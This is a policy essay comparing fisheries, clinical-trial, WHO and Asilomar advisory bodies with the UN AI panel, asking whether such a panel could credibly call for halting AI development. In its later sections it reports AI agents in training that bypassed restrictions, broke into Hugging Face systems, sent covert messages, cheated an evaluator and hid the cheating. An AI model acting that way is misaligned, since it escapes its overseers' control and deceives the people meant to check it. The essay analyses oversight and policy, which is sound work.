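| 2027 | 0 tonnes | 8,574 tonnes | In negotiation in autumn 2026 | |

The last two columns of this table may matter more than the gap between advice and limit. Norway's marine research institute (Havforskningsinstituttet) reports in *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026) that boats were on course to catch about 50% more than the 2026 limit allowed, including fish they threw back. By then the northwestern cod were also below their danger level, although ICES had estimated only a 9% chance of that happening by 2027 at the fishing rate governments chose. The institute says boats caught too much in 2025, but an ICES team had also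 been revising the assessment (ICES, 2026), so some of the apparent fall may come from better modelling rather than a real decline.

Governments have repeatedly overruled ICES but still treat it as their main source of scientific advice. The Scottish Fishermen's Federation says there are problems with how ICES formulates its advice, and the British government told the UK Parliament that it had set limits above the headline advice for 18 stocks. Yet in the Scottish Government's *European Union and the United Kingdom fisheries consultations written record 2026*, Britain and the EU still say that fisheries policy should rest on the best science, provided "principally by ICES". The governments that overruled ICES on cod also commissioned it to do more work on cod genetics and planned to ask it for a long-term strategy. ICES did not campaign for its advice itself, but *Scientists again advise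 zero cod catch in UK waters* (Cahill, 2026) reports that 29 scientists wrote to the British government in October 2026 asking it to follow the advice.

Russia withdrew from ICES in December 2025 because of the war in Ukraine, after ICES suspended its participation in March 2022. Norway and Russia now assess their shared Barents Sea cod without ICES, but Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*, say the two countries still follow the methods and catch rules agreed at ICES. Russia's continued use of them after leaving is a strong sign that it trusts them.

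ICES may keep its standing partly because ministers can ignore its advice with little consequence. If the advice were binding, Shetland's fishing leaders would presumably fight much harder over who sits on the ICES committees and how they count cod.

### Monitoring boards and the Women's Health Initiative

In clinical trials, those who receive advice to halt usually follow it. The company or agency that pays for a large trial appoints an independent board of doctors and statisticians to review the results while the trial is running. Usually only the board sees how the treated patients are doing compared with the others. It can recommend stopping because the treatment is harmful, because it is clearly working, or because the trial has little chance of finding an answer. The sponsor then decides whether to stop.

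The more often a board checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to see something alarming by chance. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the board applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one look, but about 14% with five looks evenly spaced as the results accumulate. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary before the trial begins, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

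In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data come in. It uses a number called *z*, which measures the gap between two groups of patients relative to the gap that chance would typically produce. For look number *k* out of five, the boundary is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Look | Share of the data available | Stop if *z* exceeds | Chance of so large a gap at that look if the treatment does nothing |
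|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

If the two groups are the same size and the event is fairly rare, *z* is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum. Suppose 62 treated patients and 38 untreated patients have had heart attacks. Then *z* is 24/√100, or 2.4. That would cross the boundary at the fourth look but not at the third, so the same 100 heart attacks could stop one trial but not another. The boundary is deliberately higher at the earlier look because a trial that stops early on weak evidence may leave doctors with a wrong answer for years.

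The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested a combined oestrogen and progestin pill on 16,608 postmenopausal women. Many doctors expected the pill to prevent heart disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the trial, which was due to run until 2005. Its monitoring board used O'Brien-Fleming-type stopping boundaries, but required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The designers thus decided in advance which mistake would be worse, the kind of value judgement Rudner thought scientists could not avoid.

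The board saw early signs of harm from heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. It had the researchers tell participants in 2000 and again in 2001, but let the trial continue. On 31 May 2002 it found that the breast cancer statistic had crossed the preset limit, with a *z* of 3.19 against 2.32. A combined index of the main benefits and harms also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping, NIH agreed, and in July the women learned they should stop taking the pills. American prescriptions of the leading combined pill fell by about two-thirds within a year.

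For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, the investigators counted about eight extra cases of breast cancer and seven extra heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, but also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The board had decided only whether these women should keep taking the pill in this trial, but much of the public took its decision as a verdict on whether any woman should take hormones. The participants were 63 on average, and critics have argued ever since that the results frightened younger women away from a treatment that might have helped them. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove most of the prominent warnings it had put on hormone products after the trial.

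The board's reputation survived all this, partly because anyone could check its decision against a boundary in the trial plan. A sister trial of oestrogen alone shows how much the boundary helped. By late 2003 that trial had crossed none of its boundaries, and without that guide the board's members, who had years of practice and the same data, could not agree on whether to continue. NIH itself decided to end the treatment in early 2004.

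### WHO emergency committees

WHO's emergency committees apply a definition with no numerical threshold. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the WHO Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The Director-General asks a committee of outside experts whether the event qualifies, and then decides. A declaration lets WHO issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but governments don't have to follow them.

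The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020 and split about evenly on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again the next day, when WHO knew of about 580 confirmed cases, and was still divided. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency and objected to having only two options, emergency or no emergency. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, held off. By 30 January there were about 7,800 confirmed cases. The committee advised declaring an emergency, and he did so that day.

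In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the Covid-19 emergency at the first meeting of its emergency committee. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. That month of waiting probably did more damage than the experts' one-week delay in calling the emergency.

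Eleven years earlier, critics had accused WHO of the opposite mistake. It declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009 and a pandemic that June. In some countries the pandemic declaration activated contracts to buy vaccines, and the disease then turned out milder than many had feared. WHO had kept most committee members' names secret to protect them from pressure. In 2010 the British Medical Journal reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier flu guidance had been paid by drug companies, and a Council of Europe inquiry accused WHO of wasting public money. In 2011 an official review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a good measure of the pandemic's severity. WHO now publishes the members' names.

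The experience may have made WHO more cautious, though nobody can prove it. In 2014 it didn't declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August, nearly five months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Almost 1,000 people had died by then, and reviewers later criticised WHO for being slow. The regulations contain no threshold for deaths or cases, so when critics say a committee acted too early or too late, it can't point to a number that governments chose.

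Tedros has also gone against the majority of a committee. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine members opposed it and six supported it. He explained why, and the committee continued to meet. But the United States left WHO in January 2026, citing its handling of COVID-19 and saying it had failed to show independence from its member states. The complaint went far beyond one committee, but the week in January 2020 is part of the case against WHO.

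### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. By 1973 researchers had found easy ways to join DNA from different species. Scientists at a conference that summer wrote to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy chose Berg to lead a committee, which had no threshold or definition to apply.

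In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked for the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and called for an international meeting.

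As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause, and some others thought that any rules would be a mistake. Near the end, lawyers told the participants that they could be liable if their experiments made a laboratory worker ill, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously. The meeting agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous experiments, and to keep a few experiments banned.

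In June 1976, after the seven-month halt had ended, NIH issued guidelines that followed the same approach. They set four levels of laboratory security and required researchers to use weakened bacteria for riskier work. NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, but they did not bind private companies. The feared harms didn't appear, and NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages over the following years.

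Berg and his colleagues gained public respect from this, but Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents studied the question for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests the public could have been involved from the start without seriously harming the research.

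### What the AI panels lack

The four cases differ most in how much others had decided before the experts had to give advice. The table compares the four cases and the two AI panels on five features.

| Body | Did someone commission advice on halting or raising an alarm? | Was there a rule beforehand? | Is there a measurable indicator? | Can the recipient act? | Does the decision recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
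| ICES | Yes, governments ask for catch limits | Yes, a formula | Yes, estimated weight of spawning fish | Yes, governments set limits | Every year |
| Trial boards | Yes, the sponsor asks | Yes, a stopping boundary | Yes, counts of illness and death | Yes, the sponsor can stop the trial | Several times in a trial |
| WHO committees | Yes, the Director-General asks | A definition without numbers | Case counts, but no threshold | Partly: WHO can declare an emergency but can't compel governments | With each outbreak, and again while an emergency lasts |
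| Berg's committee | The Academy asked about hazards, not for a halt | No | No | Yes, laboratories could stop, and NIH controlled grants | No |
| UN panel and Safety Report | No, governments asked for evidence | No | Many tests, but none that governments have agreed on | Governments can act, but neither panel reports to a body that can order a halt | They report regularly, but no decision on a halt follows |

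Neither AI panel fully has any of the five features. They come closest on repetition, since both publish regularly, and a panel that reports every year can correct itself. But ICES advises on a decision that governments must make each December, whereas AI development continues if governments do nothing after a panel reports.

Advisers who give advice regularly can also recover more easily from a mistake. If ICES is too pessimistic about cod one year, the next survey will probably show it, and the fishermen lose one season's income. Trial boards accumulate experience across thousands of trials. A panel's first call to halt AI development would have no such record. If companies obeyed and no disaster followed, people could not easily tell whether the halt had worked or had been unnecessary, and the swine flu episode suggests many would assume it had been unnecessary.

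Governments would have to supply most of the missing features, and they supplied only some of those for the IPCC's 1.5 °C report. The UN panel itself could propose an indicator and publish it regularly, much as ICES publishes the weight of spawning cod.

### Rules, stakes and small communities

Easy circumstances may explain the successful halts better than good rules do. A trial involves one treatment, and in 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg. An AI halt would affect some of the world's most valuable companies and two rival governments.

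Comparing cod with other fish gives this explanation some support, because ICES offers the same kind of advice on fish that cost less to protect. In October 2026 EU ministers raised the limit for Baltic sprat by 44%, in line with the scientific advice, and kept the central Baltic herring limit below the recommended level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). Ministers find it easy to follow advice that lets boats catch more. They have the most trouble when the formula gives zero for a fish that is caught alongside others, because protecting it can mean not fishing for the healthy stocks either. In the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*, the negotiators say they look beyond the advice on any single stock and consider social and economic effects.

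However, large financial stakes don't always prevent a halt. In 2006 the drug company Pfizer was testing the heart drug torcetrapib in some 15,000 patients, and had spent about $800 million on it. The monitoring board found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an established drug, and 51 among those taking the established drug alone. By the rough formula above, *z* is 31/√133, or about 2.7. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned torcetrapib, and the company's market value fell by about $21 billion on the next trading day.

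Pfizer had reasons to stop besides the board's advice. Regulators were unlikely to approve a drug that seemed to kill people, and patients' families could have sued if the company had carried on. Pfizer also didn't need to worry that a rival would sell torcetrapib instead, whereas an AI company that stops training a dangerous model can't be sure that a rival won't train a similar one.

The Berg letter is the best evidence that a small community matters, and a later appeal that Berg joined provides a comparison. In 2015 he and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, joined colleagues in urging scientists not to try altering genes that children would inherit. By then the gene-editing tool CRISPR was cheap, and thousands of laboratories used it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, which showed that one person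 could break the restraint. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Frontier AI is closer to 1974 in this respect, because only a small number of companies can train the most capable models. But having few developers isn't enough to bring about a halt. No leading AI company announced one in response to the open letter of March 2023, although that letter, like Berg's, asked for a limited pause in a specific kind of work. One difference is that Berg and several of his co-signatories could have done the experiments they asked others to put off. Most people on the UN panel would give up little if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training a model. Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, had more to give up, but he founded his own AI company that year.

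The cases suggest that an agreed rule mainly protects the adviser's credibility, while whether people follow the advice depends on what happens to those who ignore it. ICES has a precise rule and a good reputation, but boats still catch too many cod. Berg had no rule, but his colleagues complied, with their reputations and soon their grants at risk. Trial boards have both a rule and a sponsor with strong reasons to listen. This makes a pause condition more attractive for keeping a panel credible than for stopping AI companies, unless governments also penalize companies that ignore it.

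Berg doubted that Asilomar would be easy to repeat. In Nature in 2008, he recalled that most of the scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s had been at public institutions and could speak freely. Many biologists had since joined companies, where commercial interests came first. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech less than two years later.

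## Do the panels have the evidence and the speed to call a halt?

The monitoring board of a clinical trial sees how all the patients are doing before it recommends stopping. The UN panel had much less evidence when it wrote its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026. The brief covers the incident that helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and the panel has had no better occasion to call a halt since it began work.

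Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed their restrictions and broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps, and the agents communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story republished by Global Issues, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

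### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In it, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it could together cause loss of control, and that all three had now occurred in a real system. The panel did not say that OpenAI had lost control, but by the panel's definition OpenAI arguably had for a while, because it could not stop something it hadn't noticed.

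The panel's immediate lesson was that someone, unnamed in the press release, had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that safeguards were not keeping pace, as the panel had warned in July. It was more worried about how companies train agents. Under current methods, it wrote, agents can end up with goals of their own, break safety rules they know about and hide their activity.

If the main cause was poor security, OpenAI needs better security. If ordinary training produces agents that work around whatever safeguards they can understand, better security may only delay the problem, and the case for halting is much stronger. The panel thought both explanations were partly true but did not say how much each contributed.

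It also declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, but added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Anyone weighing a halt needs some idea of that probability, and one incident is too little to estimate it from. If such incidents happen at random and one occurred in a year, then at 95% confidence the true average could be anywhere from about one every 40 years to five or six a year. Even that range holds only if outsiders hear about every incident and next year's agents behave like this year's.

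The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but it made no recommendations. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned in the press release that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

### Evidence that OpenAI agreed to share

The panel did no investigating of its own but drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the period from 26 June to 13 July. But the activity that led to the break-in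 began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the weeks before 26 June, the panel presumably had little beyond OpenAI's own account.

The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This is reassuring only about the material they saw. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the investigators' access. It also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The senator's deadline for answers was 24 September, three days after the panel published its brief.

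Nobody could have made OpenAI cooperate with the investigators. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. As far as they know, everyone who has examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

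The public learned of the break-in because it affected another company. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the panel might have had no public incident to write about.

### How long the panel took

OpenAI found evidence against its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By 24 July other people in the industry were demanding details, and OpenAI would not say when it would provide them, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company's technical report and the outside investigation both appeared around 26 August, and the panel's brief followed 26 days later. The panel spent more than half of those two months waiting for other people's evidence. Its forty scientists then agreed on a text in under four weeks, which is not slow,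 and a faster panel would still have had to wait for the evidence.

The panel also wrote its July report quickly. Ressa told journalists that it took about a month and a half and that its figures went only to May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago" (United Nations transcript). The 2026 Safety Report came out in February, three months before the agents' activity began, so it couldn't cover the incident.

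Whether this is fast enough depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and use the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over *m* months.

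| Period | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the July report | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| From OpenAI's disclosure to the thematic brief | 2 | 1.5 times |
| From the July report to the next annual report, due in May 2027 | 10 | 7 times |
| From the July report's latest data to May 2027 | 12 | 10 times |

If the trend continues, just before the next annual report appears, the July report will describe models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as the latest models at that point can. An annual report is therefore poorly suited to calling for a halt. A thematic brief would suffer much less from the delay.

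But a tenfold increase in task length isn't a tenfold increase in danger. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and models do worse when a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Findings also go out of date at different rates. A benchmark score may be out of date within months, but the panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking will hold until somebody develops one.

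A panel that needs two months would be too slow in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days, and only the companies involved could have stopped it in time. But a call to halt would normally concern the training of the next generation of models, which takes months. Amodei feared a far worse incident within six to twelve months, so a panel that needed two months could still be useful.

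The panel would also have to withdraw a call for a halt quickly. If developers stopped and researchers then found a reliable way to control AI, every week the panel spent reaching consensus would delay any good the halted systems might do. The panel has said it will post updated versions of the brief, which is a start, but revising a brief is easier than telling an industry it may resume work.

### How people received the brief

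The UN's own news service mistakenly reported the brief as a recommendation. Its story on 21 September, which Global Issues carried, began by saying that the panel had "called" for changes to AI safeguards. The closest statement in the press release came from Lu, one of the panel's forty members, who said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." The panel had chosen to publish her remark beside its findings, so the mistake is understandable. It probably did little harm, because hardly anyone opposes better safeguards, but the same mistake about a halt would have been more serious.

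Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a more serious criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel started with this case, and why it treated a failure of design and oversight as a new kind of risk peculiar to AI agents. They argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They blame the company, and say the panel shifts that blame to the software when it writes about agents that cheat and sacrifice themselves.

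The panel anticipated this objection and explained in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from deliberate corporate choices. Tucker and colleagues answer that the panel then didn't follow its own caution, for example when it wrote that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. They are right about that sentence, but their account of the incident is closer to the panel's than they suggest. Agents that pursue a badly chosen goal by breaking into another company are more or less what researchers mean by misaligned agents, and a company that can't predict which shortcuts its agents will take has a control problem even if the company is entirely to blame.

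People had been arguing about this kind of language for weeks. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of AI "civilizations", critics said he was distracting people from OpenAI's responsibility, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The panel also acknowledges human responsibility. Its July report names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, a passage Salvaggio liked even though he accuses the panel of erasing the humans behind AI.

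Tucker and colleagues' strongest argument is that companies' legal liability for their misconduct is already reason enough to act, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe. The panel did discuss liability, and raised the difficulties of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. For a break-in, the critics' argument is stronger than the panel's, since Hugging Face can add up its losses and ask for compensation. But liability works by making a company pay afterwards, or fear having to. It does much less about a disaster that leaves nobody able to collect, which is the kind that would justify a halt.

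They also complain about the panel's opacity, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues did in July. In their Tech Policy Press article, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the panel had presented a smoothed-over consensus, although its mandate includes documenting disagreements. Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed published his article on the panel's links to AI companies' funders.

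Other critics wanted the panel to be bolder. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, mocked the July report for "a purely hands-off approach that would eclipse Pontius Pilate".

So avoiding recommendations didn't keep the panel out of controversy, but the controversy was fairly mild because critics mostly disputed the panel's emphasis, language and independence. Someone who blames OpenAI's management for the whole affair can still use the panel's account of what the agents did.

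### What a call to halt would have added

If the panel had ended the brief by calling on developers to stop training more capable agents until they could reliably control them, it would have had to explain why a security failure at OpenAI was a reason for OpenAI's competitors to stop. It would also have had to say precisely what should stop. The agents did their damage during internal training and testing, so a freeze on new releases would not have addressed the problem.

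Tucker and colleagues' objections would have carried more weight against a call to halt than against a finding, where they are largely a complaint about framing. They would have become an argument that forty scientists had misunderstood the problem and recommended the wrong response, and any company or government that wanted to carry on could have quoted them. Bengio's personal campaigning would have come up as well.

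On the other hand, the timing was very good for a call to halt. Earlier that month, after Coxon's resignation, the heads of three leading companies had called for slower development. If developers were waiting for a signal that others would stop too, the panel could have provided one. Some companies might have agreed to pause for a few weeks while outsiders checked every leading company for similar behaviour. Anthropic chose a six-week delay of its own in November.

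Politicians raised the subject without prompting from the panel. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, six members of the US House of Representatives from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office. The panel could have added agreement among experts from many countries that a halt was warranted, but it is doubtful that its members agreed on that.

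### Why experts disagree about severe outcomes

In a passage of the brief that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel wrote that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. More facts about the incident would not necessarily bring the two sides together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks there may not be another before something worse happens. Tucker and colleagues read much the same evidence and see a careless company. The two accounts differ mainly on what the incident implies for more capable agents.

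Much depends on whether AI's progress on tasks a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, carries over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. People who expect that weakness to last can reasonably hope that agents will go on making mistakes that people catch, while those who expect it to disappear have more reason to fear agents that plan for months and hide what they are doing.

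Anthropic has written down a threshold for how much AI is speeding up its own development, which makes it a useful test of whether anyone outside a company can tell when a condition holds. The threshold is met when the capabilities of Anthropic's models improve, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a published METR assessment that the company had probably crossed it already.

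Cotra hadn't seen the full evidence, and neither has the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because it might help other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. A panel would struggle to report on this threshold even with full access.

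Some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. The UN panel's definition covers an agent that nobody can stop for an afternoon as well as one that nobody can ever stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by how severely they affect people and how hard they are to interrupt. The Hugging Face incident would rank low on severity. It was somewhat harder to interrupt, since it went on for weeks, but it lasted that long mainly because nobody had noticed it. A panel that called for a halt to prevent loss of control would need to specify how severe and how lasting a loss it meant.

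### What a defensible call would need

Investigators would need to see more than a company chooses to show them. METR wants them to be able to search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. Such experiments could help show whether OpenAI's agents misbehaved because of how OpenAI trained them or because of where it put them, the point on which the panel and its critics differ most. But these experiments take time, and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident had six days. By comparison, METR's *Updates* describe a later exercise in which two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several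 new weaknesses.

The panel would also need to know how often agents misbehave. That requires counting both the incidents and the runs in which nothing went wrong, and at present only the companies could supply either number. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A shared reporting system that covered internal testing would help more than a better analysis of one break-in.

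The forty members may also disagree about the risk. Suppose 20 of them put the chance of a severe loss of control at 0.1% and the other 20 put it at 20%. The average is about 10%, which no member believes. If the panel called for a halt based on that average, it would be announcing a consensus that didn't exist, but if it stayed silent, it would hide that half its members were very worried. Publishing the members' estimates without names would be more honest than either, and would fit the panel's mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus.

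Better access may be the hardest of these to get because of who the members are. Anthropic kept METR from publishing evidence that might help its competitors. It would be unlikely to show the same material to forty people from 37 countries, including two Chinese members and one Russian, and the US government might not let it. Yet a call to halt would carry weight with rival governments largely because the panel includes members from those countries. A small team of testers could examine the secret material and give the panel only its conclusions, but the panel would then be asking governments to stop AI development based on evidence its members had not seen.
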